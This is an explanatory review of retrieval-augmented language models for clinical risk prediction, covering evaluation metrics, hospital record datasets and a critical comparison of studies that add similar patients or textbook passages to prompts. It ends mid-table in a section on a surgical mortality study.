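# Retrieval-augmented language models for clinical risk prediction: reliability and failure modes

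## What is clinical risk prediction, and what does retrieval add?

Clinical risk prediction estimates the chance that a patient will have a particular outcome, such as death, readmission, or a move to intensive care, within a stated time. These estimates have long come from short clinical scores and from statistical models that hospitals trained on their own past records. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Some researchers add a search step that fetches relevant material before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

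Suppose a 71-year-old woman arrives by ambulance at an emergency department with a fever and shortness of breath. The triage nurse records a heart rate of 118, a breathing rate of 28, a blood pressure of 98/60 and an oxygen saturation of 91%. She has been hospitalized twice in the past year. Will she need intensive care within 24 hours? *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning* explains that an early answer is useful because crowding delays care, delays lead to deaths, and a prediction can identify high-risk patients while beds and staff are short.

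### What the hospital knows, and when

Her electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital's digital file on her. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the contents of these files at one large Boston hospital: laboratory values, microbiology cultures, prescriptions and the doses staff gave, clinicians' orders, billing codes for diagnoses and procedures, and free text such as discharge summaries and radiology reports.

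These items enter the record at different times. Vital signs appear within minutes, while trained coders assign the diagnosis codes for a stay only after reviewing the signed notes. A code for septic shock can therefore be filed under today's visit even though nobody knew of it at triage. This is why the prediction time matters. It is the moment when the model makes its estimate, and no entry added later may count. *EHR-RAG* (Cao, Chen and Guo, 2026) represents each event in a record as a concept, a value and a timestamp τ; at prediction time τ\*, the usable history is the set of events with τ ≤ τ\*. A test that breaks this rule lets information about the outcome into the model's input, which is called data leakage.

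The prediction time also determines what the model predicts, even when two tasks both concern "ICU transfer". Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, use what staff know at triage to predict intensive care within 24 hours. Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHRSHOT*, predict at 11:59 pm on the day of admission, look ahead to the end of the stay, and ignore transfers that have already happened that day. If our patient goes to intensive care at 6 pm on the day she is admitted, she is a positive case under the first definition and is excluded from the test under the second.

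### Two ways to make the prediction

A conventional model works from the hospital's earlier patients. Data scientists take several thousand past emergency visits, cut each record off at triage, and turn what remains into a row of numbers such as age, heart rate and admissions in the past year. Each row carries a label: 1 if the patient reached intensive care within 24 hours, 0 if not. Logistic regression then finds the weights b that best fit the labels in

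p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

where the x's are the patient's numbers and p is her estimated risk. Gradient-boosted trees, of which XGBoost and CatBoost are common versions, replace the weighted sum with many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. For longer histories Wornow and colleagues give every medical concept its own column and fill it with the number of times the concept occurs before the prediction time. The developers check the finished model on records that they kept out of the training. It predicts one outcome only, and a new outcome needs new labels.

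With a language model, someone writes the patient's record as text and adds a question, and the model generates a reply. Brown and colleagues supplied age, race, means of arrival, triage vital signs and counts of earlier stays as JSON, a plain-text list of field names and values, and asked for a prediction and its likelihood. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* used prose from the history and examination sections of the first physician's note, with the instruction "Please return whether the patient should be admitted to hospital". A prompt is called zero-shot if it contains no solved examples and few-shot if it contains a few. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* (Stamm, Bader-El-Den and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this direct use from work in which a generative model only prepares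 data for a conventional predictor, for instance by filling gaps or turning notes into columns.

The appeal of language models is clearest for small hospitals. Brown and colleagues note that community hospitals may lack the data, computing power and staff to build their own model, and a language model needs no local training before use. It can also read free text. Chen, Ruan and Chen (2025), in *Predicting 30-Day Postoperative Mortality and American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, point out that the established tools for surgical risk rely on coded data and don't use clinical notes. A language model can also explain its estimates in sentences that a doctor can dispute, though a persuasive explanation may well accompany a wrong estimate.

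### How retrieval works

Without retrieval, a language model can draw only on its training and the prompt. The training cannot have included our patient's latest discharge summary, and may have covered the relevant guideline thinly or in an old edition. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG as a way of training models to combine the knowledge stored in their parameters with an external memory. The term now also covers systems, including many clinical ones, that leave the language model unchanged and only add retrieved text to the prompt.

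Before retrieval, software splits the source text into chunks, which often overlap so that a sentence at a boundary is more likely to stay whole. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* used chunks of 512, 256 and 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), each sharing 50 tokens with its neighbour. A separate model converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. A database stores the embeddings alongside the original text.

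The same embedding model converts each incoming question into a vector, and the search finds the chunks nearest to it. A common measure of nearness between a query q and a chunk d is the cosine of the angle between them, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is 1 when they point the same way. Some systems combine this with a score for shared words, which helps with drug names and abbreviations. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* combined the two scores and kept the top 20 chunks. The software then adds the top-ranked chunks to the prompt alongside the question, and the language model writes its answer.

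For our patient, a query about infection and breathing difficulty might retrieve a paragraph on last year's pneumonia. This basic search tests only for similarity, not whether the paragraph is true, still current, or the one that matters most. It is especially weak with numbers. As Cao and colleagues explain, text embeddings capture meaning well but magnitude badly, so a normal kidney test result and an alarming one can have similar embeddings.

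### Three things to retrieve

The search may retrieve records of similar past patients, medical reference text, or parts of the patient's own record. Each source supplies different information, and evidence that one helps does not show that the others do.

Retrieval can find similar patients whose outcomes are known and give them to the model as solved examples. Brown and colleagues grouped patients by their measurements and then showed the model the five nearest ones with their labels. *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* embedded each patient's row of data as text and retrieved the 20 nearest. This method needs labelled local records, so it loses part of the advantage of a model that can predict without them. Small samples also provide little information about rare events. If one emergency patient in twenty went to intensive care, five patients drawn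 at random would include no such case about 77% of the time, and a search for close matches may or may not improve on that.

Reference text supplies general medical knowledge. Chen and colleagues split an anaesthesia textbook, *Miller's Anesthesia*, into passages and added the best-matching ones to a prompt that also set out the model's role, the task and the answer format. A textbook can explain why low blood pressure with an infection is dangerous, but not what share of such patients a particular hospital sends to intensive care, which depends partly on local practice and free beds.

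Retrieval from the patient's own record selects parts of it for the model and adds no outside knowledge. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for not including the whole record: it is often too long for the model's input limit, most of it is irrelevant to the task, and processing it takes time and money. Patients in the EHRSHOT dataset have 6,174 recorded events on average. However, selection can leave out relevant information. A doctor can check a doubtful claim against the note it came from, but would have to read the full record to discover a note that the search missed.

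Some systems use all of these. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jeon, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a network of medical concepts, in which a language model has scored each diagnosis for severity from 1 to 20 after reading retrieved literature. The system traces the patient's visits through that network, then adds passages from the notes and information about the most similar patients. If such a system predicts well, only tests that remove one component at a time can show which components improved its predictions.

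Each added step can also introduce errors. The search can return stale context, meaning information that was once true of the patient but no longer is. The language model can generate a claim that its source material does not support, which researchers call a hallucination. It also writes its probability as text, with no guarantee that three in ten of the patients to whom it assigns 30% will go to intensive care. As Brown and colleagues complain, the vendors of many commercial models do not document their design or training data in detail. This limits what outsiders can examine, so they have to test the predictions against what happened to patients.

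### How to score a prediction

Suppose a model has assessed ten emergency patients, three of whom went to intensive care within 24 hours. The figures are invented.

| Patient | Predicted probability | Intensive care within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Yes |
| B | 0.80 | No |
| C | 0.60 | Yes |
| D | 0.50 | No |
| E | 0.40 | Yes |
| F | 0.30 | No |
| G | 0.20 | No |
| H | 0.10 | No |
| I | 0.10 | No |
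| J | 0.10 | No |

Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients who will have the outcome above those who will not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains AUROC as the proportion of pairs, each made up of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted probability. Here there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. A ranks above all seven patients without the outcome, C above six and E above five, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

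To act on the numbers, a hospital needs a threshold. If it flags everyone at 0.5 or above, it flags A, B, C and D. Two of those four went to intensive care, so precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, is 0.50. The flags caught two of the three real cases, so recall, also called sensitivity, is 0.67. Specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged, is 5/7, or 0.71. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

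F1 = 2 × (0.50 × 0.67) / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57.

Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises F1 to 0.75 without any change to the model. F1 also depends on which outcome counts as positive. At the 0.5 threshold, the F1 for predicting "no intensive care" is 0.77, and averaging it with the F1 for predicting intensive care at the same threshold gives 0.67. This average is called macro-F1, and many papers on language models report it.

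AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. A common approximation, average precision, averages the precision at each real case down the ranking: 1/1 at A, 2/3 at C and 3/5 at E, which gives 0.76. A random ranking would score around 0.3 in a large group with this outcome rate, so an AUPRC means little without the outcome rate. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) repeats the common view that AUPRC is particularly informative for rare outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues disagree because the measure ignores correctly unflagged patients and has no clear interpretation. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), McDermott, Zhang and colleagues argue on mathematical grounds that AUPRC is not generally superior to AUROC. AUPRC does reflect a model's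 precision, which AUROC may not reveal, but it is not a replacement for AUROC.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The ten probabilities add up to 4.0, so the model predicted four admissions to intensive care, and there were three. Among the four flagged patients, the average prediction was 0.70 and the observed rate was 0.50. Among the other six, the average prediction was 0.20 and the observed rate was 0.17. The model seems to overestimate risk for the sickest patients, although ten patients are far too few to rule out chance. Ranking measures such as the AUROC cannot detect this fault. Dividing every probability in the table by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.86 but reduce the expected number of admissions to 0.4.

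The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. Patient A contributes (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 and patient B contributes (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64. The mean over all ten patients is 0.158. Giving everyone the average risk of 0.3 would score 0.21, so the model's predictions are informative. Dividing its probabilities by ten raises its score to 0.264, which is worse than giving everyone the average risk. This comparison is essential when outcomes are rare. If 2% of patients have the outcome, giving everyone a risk of 2% scores about 0.02, which looks very good even though it doesn't distinguish between patients.

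None of these figures takes account of what a mistake costs. Net benefit does, by subtracting false alarms from true ones at an exchange rate set by the threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

A threshold of 0.2 means accepting up to four needless alerts for each useful one. At that threshold, the model flags seven of the ten patients, three of them correctly, so its net benefit is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.20. Flagging all ten would give 0.125 and flagging nobody would give 0, so by this measure the model is worth using.

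### The two main test datasets

Many published tests use one of two de-identified collections of hospital records. One of these, MIMIC-IV, comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The version that Johnson and colleagues describe covers adults who entered the hospital's emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019, and includes free-text notes as well as coded data. *M3*, a paper on querying the dataset in ordinary language, reports about 365,000 people and 546,000 hospital stays in a more recent release.

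The EHRSHOT dataset contains the coded medical histories of 6,739 Stanford Medicine patients, including many who were never in an emergency department or intensive care unit, and includes 15 prediction tasks. Wornow and colleagues removed the clinical notes before releasing it, so it can test how well a model handles long histories but not how well it interprets notes.

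## Does showing the model similar past patients improve its predictions?

Predicting from similar past patients is older than language models. The simplest version finds the five or ten past patients most like the new one and uses the share who had the outcome as the risk estimate. If two of our emergency patient's five nearest neighbours went to intensive care, her estimated risk is 40%. *MED-COPILOT* (2026), which describes a medical assistant that searches both guidelines and past cases, cites work of this kind in intensive care from 2015 onwards. Most of those researchers used patient similarity on its own to make predictions. More recently, several groups have put the neighbours into a language model's prompt.

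The results conflict, partly because adding similar patients to a prompt changes several things at once. The prompt gains examples with known outcomes, which also show how often the outcome occurs among those patients, and the instructions around the record usually change too. A better score after retrieval therefore doesn't show that the patients' similarity caused the improvement.

### Two GPT-4 studies

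In May 2024, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of how well GPT-4 predicts hospital admission from the emergency department. They used records from more than 864,000 visits to seven hospitals, of which 159,857 (18.5%) ended in admission. The records included coded data, such as vital signs, and triage nurses' notes. For comparison, the team trained XGBoost on the coded data and a small medical language model, Bio-Clinical-BERT, on the notes, then combined the two in an ensemble.

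Mount Sinai's *AI spotlight leveraging generative AI to predict ER admissions* lists what GPT-4 received in different runs: only the new patient's data, ten example patients, ten similar patients found by a search, the ensemble's probabilities, or combinations of these.

| Predictor | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.79 | 0.48 | 77.5% |
| GPT-4 with similar patients | 0.82 | 0.56 | 81.3% |
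| GPT-4 with similar patients and the ensemble's probabilities | 0.87 | 0.71 | 83.1% |
| Conventional ensemble alone | 0.88 | 0.72 | 82.9% |
| "Not admitted" for every patient | 0.50 | 0.19 | 81.5% |

The "not admitted" row is calculated by assuming that the tested visits had the same 18.5% admission rate as the full set. If so, zero-shot GPT-4 was less accurate than always predicting "not admitted", and retrieval only brought it up to roughly that level. The accuracy figures are therefore poor evidence that retrieval helped. The AUROC and AUPRC are better evidence, because both rose and a mere change in how readily GPT-4 answered "admit" could not have raised them.

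The jump to 0.87 came in a run where the prompt contained the ensemble's own probability for the patient. Copying that number would have scored 0.878, and GPT-4 scored 0.874. Mount Sinai fairly calls the two results "statistically similar", but that also means GPT-4 added nothing measurable to the ensemble's ranking. Only a hospital with such an ensemble can use this set-up, though it might still want GPT-4's written reasons. A later Mount Sinai study, *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, compared triage nurses' predictions with those of a conventional ensemble of the same two kinds of model. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.894 on a dataset of 1.82 million visits, 17.5% of which ended in admission.

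By contrast, Brown and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center concluded that retrieval did not help. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with CatBoost, a conventional model, on two prediction tasks. The first was discharge within 24 hours, using 28,880 Vanderbilt records, and the second was a move to intensive care within 24 hours of triage, using 393,576 records from MIMIC-IV. They had expected well-chosen examples to bring the language models close to CatBoost's performance.

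### How Vanderbilt chose the neighbours

The procedure worked on numbers, with no text embeddings:

1. Draw 1,500 records at random from the dataset and divide them into two groups, D₁ and D₂. Patients in D₁ get their neighbours from D₂ and the other way round, which lowers the risk that a patient's own outcome leaks into the prompt.
2. Sort D₂ into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and shifts them until every record belongs to its nearest centre. To pick k, start at 2 and go up, tracking the sum of squared distances between records and their centres, and settle on the point where more clusters stop reducing it much.
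3. For a patient x in D₁, find the nearest cluster by Euclidean distance, d(x, y) = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², where i runs over the fields of the record.
4. Within that cluster, take the five records closest to x and put them in the prompt with their outcomes. If the cluster holds fewer than five, fill the gap with random records from D₂.
5. Swap the groups and repeat.

The team also tried larger numbers of examples and saw no noticeable advantage beyond five.

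Euclidean distance gives a difference of ten years in age the same weight as a difference of ten heartbeats a minute, regardless of which matters more for the outcome. Missing values make this worse. Brown and colleagues replaced every missing number with −1, reasoning that a clinician typing into a chatbot would not fill gaps statistically. Suppose the nurse had not recorded our patient's oxygen saturation. A past patient identical to her in every other field, with a recorded saturation of 91%, would be at a distance of 92. A past patient who also lacked a saturation reading and differed only in heart rate, at 60 against her 118, would be at a distance of 58. The search would rank the second patient as more similar. The article doesn't describe rescaling the fields before calculating distance, which would reduce this distortion but not remove it. The −1 also appears in the prompt, where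 GPT-4 has to infer that it means a missing value.

### Better probabilities with the same ranking

| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-3.5, five neighbours | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4, five neighbours | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
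| CatBoost | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

On the intensive-care task, adding the neighbours cut GPT-4's Brier score by nearly a third but barely changed its AUROC. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4's zero-shot risk estimates were much too high. Most sets of five neighbours would have contained at most one intensive-care patient, and including them lowered the estimates for nearly everyone. The neighbours gave GPT-4 some information about how rare the outcome is, but almost none about which patients are likely to have it.

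GPT-3.5's AUROC of 0.517 is barely above chance, even though its Brier score of 0.060 looks excellent beside GPT-4's. This can happen when the outcome is rare. If the outcome rate is p, predicting the average risk for everyone gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), and predicting zero risk for everyone gives p. A model with no ability to rank patients can't beat p(1 − p), so a score of 0.060 implies that about 6% of the tested patients, or fewer, went to intensive care. GPT-3.5 could have gotten this score by confidently answering "no" almost every time.

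GPT-4 improved to 0.152 with neighbours, but by the same arithmetic, predicting 6% for every patient would have scored about 0.06, which is far better. On the discharge task, predicting 50% for every patient scores 0.25, about the same as GPT-4 scored with or without neighbours.

One result in the table looks like a gain in ranking, with GPT-3.5 rising from 0.517 to 0.608 on intensive care. But its Brier score got worse, as one would expect if it began to predict high risk for some patients and was often wrong. On discharge, showing GPT-3.5 similar past patients made it worse on both measures.

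These figures are also less certain than they appear. Brown and colleagues give 95% intervals of about ±0.01 around the language models' AUROCs, but with 1,500 patients and perhaps 90 intensive-care cases, ordinary sampling error for an AUROC near 0.6 is closer to ±0.06. The published intervals seem to describe the average over 30 resamplings of the data, which varies much less than the result in a new sample of patients would. The gap of nearly 0.3 between GPT-4 and CatBoost is far larger than the sampling error, but a change of 0.008 is well within it.

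CatBoost trained on nine tenths of each full dataset at a time, while GPT-4 saw five labelled patients. For the discharge task, the team had also picked the 15 features that mattered most to an earlier CatBoost model. These came from the hospital's audit logs, which record how staff use a patient's file. This selection also favoured CatBoost, but the gap was even wider on the intensive care task, where the team describes no such selection.

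### Privacy and fairness

A hospital that sends records to an outside company may first have to make personal details less specific or remove them. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the tests at three levels of reduced demographic detail, all of which left out sex. At the first level, they sorted each remaining demographic feature into four to eight categories. At the second they used two categories, such as white and not white, and at the third they removed all demographics. Each cell below gives the AUROC for discharge, then for intensive care.

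| Model | Original data | 4–8 categories | 2 categories | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.537 / 0.517 | 0.573 / 0.526 | 0.575 / 0.515 | 0.557 / 0.514 |
| GPT-3.5, five neighbours | 0.512 / 0.608 | 0.557 / 0.631 | 0.543 / 0.605 | 0.522 / 0.564 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.629 / 0.602 | 0.657 / 0.633 | 0.640 / 0.609 | 0.649 / 0.601 |
| GPT-4, five neighbours | 0.638 / 0.610 | 0.610 / 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.620 | 0.605 / 0.530 |
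| CatBoost | 0.847 / 0.894 | 0.844 / 0.894 | 0.845 / 0.892 | 0.846 / 0.894 |

CatBoost's scores hardly changed. The language models' scores changed more, in no consistent direction, and several models did better on blurred data than on the originals. Brown and colleagues worry that language models rely on demographics when they make zero-shot predictions. Their results support this only weakly, since zero-shot GPT-4 scored 0.602 on intensive care with demographics and 0.601 without them. When GPT-4 had neighbours, removing demographics lowered its score from 0.610 to 0.530. But removing age and race changes which neighbours the search returns as well as the information given to the model, and the experiment can't separate those effects. The team says the pattern isn't the trade-off it expected, and that other fields may stand in for the missing demographics.

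For fairness, the team compared white patients with all others, patients under 50 with those aged 50 or over, and men with women. One measure was the average absolute odds difference between two groups a and b,

½ |FPRₐ − FPR_b| + ½ |TPRₐ − TPR_b|,

where TPR is recall and FPR is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags. The other, statistical parity difference, is the gap between the groups in how often the model flags anyone at all. Zero is perfect on both. Three groupings, two measures and two datasets make 12 comparisons. Zero-shot GPT-4 was significantly fairer than CatBoost in all 12 and GPT-4 with neighbours in 10, while zero-shot GPT-3.5 was fairer in six. Neighbours made GPT-3.5 fairer by race and age on MIMIC-IV and did not help it on the Vanderbilt data.

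These are not strong reasons to prefer GPT-4. A model that flags nobody, or flags patients at random, has the same error rates in every group and so gets the best possible score of zero on these fairness measures. Statistical parity also penalises a model for flagging older patients more often, even if they need intensive care more often. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's fairness came with poor predictions for every group, and they doubt that this fairness could justify using the model.

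### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement between the Mount Sinai and Vanderbilt results was present before any retrieval. Zero-shot GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.79 at Mount Sinai and about 0.6 on both of Vanderbilt's tasks. The inputs were very different. Mount Sinai's triage notes described why the patient came, and a model trained on medical text can use a phrase like "crushing chest pain". Vanderbilt's intensive-care prompt held only coded triage fields, with no reason for the visit. Its discharge prompt relied heavily on audit-log features, and general medical training teaches a model little about how staff activity in a patient's file relates to discharge the next day. CatBoost's results show that these fields contain plenty of information, but a model needs many labelled records to learn how to use it. *ClinicRealm*, a large benchmark of language models against conventional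 ones, tests notes and coded data separately.

The neighbours also differed. Vanderbilt's search had at most 1,500 records to choose from, excluding the patient's own group. If the groups were equal, the intensive-care pool held fewer than 50 patients who had the outcome. Mount Sinai had hundreds of thousands of visits available and a more common outcome. At its admission rate, ten random visits would include at least one admission 87% of the time, while five random records from Vanderbilt's intensive-care pool would usually include no cases. The −1 problem also distorts the search where records are incomplete. All of these differences favour Mount Sinai's retrieval, but nobody has run both designs on the same patients, so the relative importance of each difference is guesswork.

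### Similar patients against random ones

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of similarity in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*. They used 14,164 MIMIC-IV records of cancer patients who had left hospital alive, covering 11 types of cancer. They gave each discharge summary to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and asked whether the patient would die within 90 days, which happened in 16.1% of the records. The model had to answer with one word for survival or another for death. The risk score was the probability the model assigned to the death word divided by the combined probability of both words.

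The team ran every prompt on the same 5,666 test records. Some prompts contained only the patient's note. Others placed five labelled patients before the note, either the nearest neighbours by text embedding or five drawn at random. The method they were replicating used different instructions with and without examples, so they also wrote a note-only prompt whose wording matched the one with examples.

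| Prompt | Mean AUROC | Accuracy | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note alone, original wording | 0.828 | 46.9% | 69% |
| Note alone, matched wording | 0.858 | 75.1% | 36% |
| Five random patients | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18% |
| Five similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18% |
| Note alone, matched wording, fitted threshold | 0.858 | 86.5% | 9% |
| "Survives" for every patient | 0.500 | 83.6% | 0% |

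Similar patients were no better than random ones as examples. The pooled difference in AUROC was 0.006, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.018. This is within the team's ±0.03 margin for equivalence, though the team set that margin after seeing early results for three of the cancers. Both kinds of example made the model's ranking of patients worse than the note alone did. Rewording the question without adding examples changed the mean AUROC by 0.03, as much as the entire gain from retrieval at Mount Sinai. Because the Mount Sinai comparison used differently worded prompts, the wording could have produced that gain.

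Showing Qwen3-8B similar patients made it much more accurate, but accuracy alone overstated the value of choosing similar ones. Without examples, the model predicted death for more than twice as many patients as died. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* had found a similar tendency in GPT-3.5-turbo, which recommended admission for most patients who needed it and for a similarly high share of those who did not. Examples reduced Qwen3-8B's over-prediction, but random patients worked as well as similar ones. A higher threshold, fitted for each cancer on separate labelled records, also reduced over-prediction and beat both kinds of example in all 11 cancers.

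None of this made the model better at identifying the patients who would die. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.75 with the note alone, 0.69 with similar patients and 0.65 with the fitted threshold. For eight of the 11 cancers, the model with similar patients did no better than a rule predicting that everyone survives.

The Brier score repeated the Vanderbilt pattern in a newer model. It fell from 0.227 for the note alone to 0.144 with similar patients and 0.145 with random ones, while the ranking got worse. Giving every patient the death rate for their type of cancer would have scored about 0.13. (Whether recalibration can rescue such probabilities is a separate question, which comes later.)

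### Why the neighbours did not help

The search found informative neighbours, but they were much less informative than the patient's own note. When Zhan and colleagues ignored the language model and used the share of deaths among the five neighbours as the risk score, the AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for five random patients. The patient's own note gave an AUROC of 0.86.

To see how the examples affected the answers, the team fitted a regression within each cancer:

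z_examples = β₀ + β₁ z_note + β₂ d + error.

Here z_note is the model's log-odds of death from the note alone, z_examples is its log-odds with five examples added, and d is the number of deaths among those examples. All three are standardised. If the examples had not changed the model's estimate, β₁ would be 1 and β₂ would be 0. With similar patients as examples, β₁ was 0.55 and β₂ was 0.43, so the model had partly replaced a good estimate with a count of deaths among the examples.

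When the five example patients were chosen at random, the death count still had a weight of 0.17. The number of deaths among random patients has no bearing on the new patient, so this is direct evidence that showing more deaths pushes the answer towards death. This matters for studies such as *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, a test of death prediction after bleeding in the brain whose few-shot prompts contained only patients who had died. Such prompts could raise the predicted risk for every patient.

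Zhan and colleagues also shuffled the five outcomes among the similar patients, so that a survivor's note might carry the label of someone who died. The AUROC did not fall. This is a limited test, because in 48% of records all five similar patients had the same outcome and shuffling changed nothing. In a further run on development data, the model ranked patients slightly better in all 11 cancers when it was shown random patients, chosen to include as many deaths as the similar ones.

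The examples may instead have done harm by making the prompt longer. Five extra discharge summaries lengthened it from about 2,700 tokens to 16,000, and language models use long prompts less reliably. The team did not pad a note-only prompt with irrelevant text to check. Shorter examples did less harm, but either explanation could account for that. When summaries of at most 250 words replaced the full notes, the AUROC was 0.847 with similar patients and 0.854 without.

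The model seems to have retained the information about the patient when it was shown examples. On the development data, the AUROC of its answers fell from 0.846 without examples to 0.795 with them, while that of a simple classifier trained on its internal activations fell only from 0.860 to 0.845. Most of the decline therefore arose when the model turned those activations into an answer, although the activations also encode the example patients' outcomes, which may have helped the classifier.

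### Where similar patients may still help

Finding similar patients with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer and larger retrieval model, recovered part of the loss. With these examples, the model ranked patients better than with random ones, by 0.021, but still worse than with the note alone, by 0.019. The larger Qwen3-32B also did best with no examples, scoring 0.871, compared with 0.855 with random patients and 0.848 with similar ones. These models are modest by late-2026 standards and come from a single family, and the test used discharge summaries from one hospital. Discharge summaries often come close to stating the prognosis. Some record a transfer to hospice, although removing those patients didn't change the conclusions.

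The method that Zhan and colleagues replicated had produced a real gain in one case when Anil and colleagues tested it in 2026, using two versions of Llama-3 on 503 breast cancer and 475 glioma patients. For glioma, a brain cancer, the larger version's AUROC rose from 0.742 with full notes and no examples to 0.813 with summarised notes and five similar patients. For breast cancer, it fell from 0.765 to 0.741, but the difference was not significant. The study did not test random patients as examples, and it introduced the summaries and the examples together, so their effects can't be separated. The task also differed from the one Zhan and colleagues used. Anil and colleagues predicted survival 14 months or five years after diagnosis, and early notes may be much less informative about that outcome.

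Zhan and colleagues suggest that neighbours help when they are about as informative as the patient's own record. This would fit the Mount Sinai results, where GPT-4 scored 0.79 when ranking patients from triage data and a model trained on local records reached 0.88, so past patients could add information. In the cancer cohorts, Qwen3-8B scored 0.858 from the note alone, already matching the 0.855 of the best text classifier trained on each cancer's labelled patients. Vanderbilt fits the explanation less well, because it had the most to gain from local data but gained almost nothing. Five neighbours, chosen from a small pool by a crude distance measure, may have been too few.

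Jeon and colleagues make the strongest recent claim that similar patients improve predictions. Their knowledge-graph system adds five similar patients to the prompt, chosen by the Jaccard similarity of their recent diagnoses, procedures and drugs. This is the number of items two patients share divided by the number of distinct items in their combined records. With GPT-4o-mini on MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston data, removing the five patients lowered macro-F1 from 0.82 to 0.75 for death and from 0.87 to 0.81 for readmission. Sensitivity for death fell from 0.71 to 0.50.

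Those are large drops, but macro-F1 and sensitivity both depend on how often the model predicts death, and the ablation includes neither an AUROC nor a run with random patients. The neighbours may have improved the ranking of patients by risk, or they may only have made the model predict death more often. The standard deviations over three runs were below 0.06, a bound almost as large as a drop of 0.07. The choice of similarity measure hardly mattered on MIMIC-IV, where three measures gave macro-F1 scores between 0.879 and 0.883 for death. Newer models did somewhat better in the full system, with OpenAI's o3 reaching 0.845 on MIMIC-III, but Jeon and colleagues didn't repeat the removal test with them.

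Similar patients can also be used to train the language model. *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025) describes KAMELEON, which fine-tunes a language model on similar labelled visits. It then passes the language model's prediction and reasoning to a conventional model, the reverse of the order at Mount Sinai, where GPT-4 received the ensemble's probability. KAMELEON's conventional model learns during training how much weight to give the language model's answer, whereas GPT-4 had no training in how much to rely on the ensemble's probability.

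## Does retrieving medical reference text improve its predictions?

Unlike a similar past patient's record, a textbook passage doesn't include a known outcome, so it can help only if the language model lacks some general medical knowledge or fails to apply it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless reported that textbook passages raised the F1 score for predicting death after surgery about fivefold. They tested Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, on records from Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in Taiwan.

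### The surgery study

Each patient's prompt contained the last anaesthesia assessment before surgery and condensed discharge summaries from up to five earlier hospital stays. A search added the eight passages of *Miller's Anesthesia* that best matched the patient, and some prompts also included solved examples. The model had to predict whether the patient would die in hospital within 30 days of surgery. Patients who left in critical condition against medical advice and were not readmitted within those 30 days also counted as deaths.

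Of the 24,491 patients, 520 (2.1%) died by this definition. The team compared its models on 4,899 patients, of whom 96 died and 4,803 survived. Recall and specificity are easier to judge as numbers of patients:

deaths caught = recall × 96

false alarms = (1 − specificity) × 4,803

The full system had a recall of 0.9375 and a specificity of 0.9584, so it correctly predicted 90 deaths and raised 200 false alarms. The table gives the corresponding counts for the other versions and for two XGBoost models, which the team tuned using different hyperparameter searches.

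| Predictor | Deaths caught (of 96) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, patient's notes only | 54 | 2,333 | 0.04 |
| Llama with solved examples | 84 | 1,732 | 0.09 |
| Llama with textbook passages | 68 | 410 | 0.24 |
| Llama with both | 90 | 200 | 0.47 |
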